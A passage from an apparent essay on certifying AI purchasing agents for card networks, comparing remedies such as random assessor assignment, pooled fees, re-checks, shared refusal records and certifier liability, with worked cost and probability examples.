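Data from the networks could settle much of this. If bearing losses makes a certifier stricter, American Express should refuse a larger share of similar applicants than Visa or Mastercard, and the agents it approves should have lower loss rates on similar orders. If the three networks' results look the same, either reputation is enough to keep all of them careful or none of them is very careful. Re-checking the agents they approved would show which explanation is right.

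### Remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Applicants can't choose a lenient assessor | Applicants may move to another scheme |
| Pooled fees | Assessors earn the same whether the agent passes or fails | Somebody has to pay into the pool |
| Re-checks | A second assessor repeats some of the tests | The agent may have changed since the first test |
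| Published refusals | Merchants can see how strict a certifier is | Honest applicants may stay away |
| Liability | Certifiers pay for careless approvals | Small assessors may be unable to pay |

Re-checks are probably the best place to start, because a certifier can introduce them without anyone's cooperation. If each report had a 20% chance of being re-checked, an assessor that falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them re-checked. Repeating an agent's tests should also be cheaper than sending engineers back to a factory. But the assessor must keep a record of the agent's exact configuration, and the re-check must happen before the developer retires that version of the model.

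Rejected applicants can try again, which is one reason to keep track of refusals. In the worked example, a bad applicant has a 50% chance of passing. With three independent attempts, the chance rises to 87.5%, and bad agents would make up 28% of those certified instead of 19%. A certifier could limit attempts, but an applicant could then go to another certifier that didn't know about the earlier failures. A shared record of refusals would prevent that. To avoid scaring off honest applicants, certifiers could share the names of rejected applicants only with one another and publish the totals. They should also give each rejected applicant the reasons, so that a developer can challenge a refusal meant to keep out a rival.

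Edelman also proposes that regulators collect complaints about certified companies or require certifiers to publish them. These complaints would have exposed TRUSTe's record earlier, but an agent's competitors could file false ones.

His stronger proposal is to make certifiers liable when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. Certifiers are unlikely to accept this liability voluntarily. TRUSTe's terms barred users from relying on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Liability also works poorly if victims can rarely prove carelessness. Suppose an assessor saves $10,000 by skipping some tests and has a 2% chance of having to pay for a bad approval. The payment would have to exceed $500,000 to make the shortcut unprofitable. If re-checks raised the chance to 20%, the payment would only have to exceed $50,000, an amount a small assessor could more easily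 insure against.

Pooled fees could help small developers as well as reduce the conflict of interest. If 1,000 agents each needed a $20,000 assessment every year, the total cost would be $20 million. Spread over a billion purchases, that is 2 cents per purchase, so a hobbyist whose agent made 100 purchases would pay $2. But delegated buying is still rare. With only ten million purchases, the levy would be $2 per purchase, as much as the merchant in the earlier example earned on a $100 sale, so the card networks would probably have to pay most of the cost at first.

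Random assignment is the hardest to arrange. Gujarat's regulator could require a factory to accept the auditor it was assigned, because the factory had no other regulator to turn to. An agent's operator can choose among several certificates, so a scheme that assigned strict assessors might lose applicants to one that didn't. The card networks could avoid this by using a common pool of assessors. The framework that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are developing would be a natural place to set one up, but each network would have to accept findings from an assessor it hadn't chosen.
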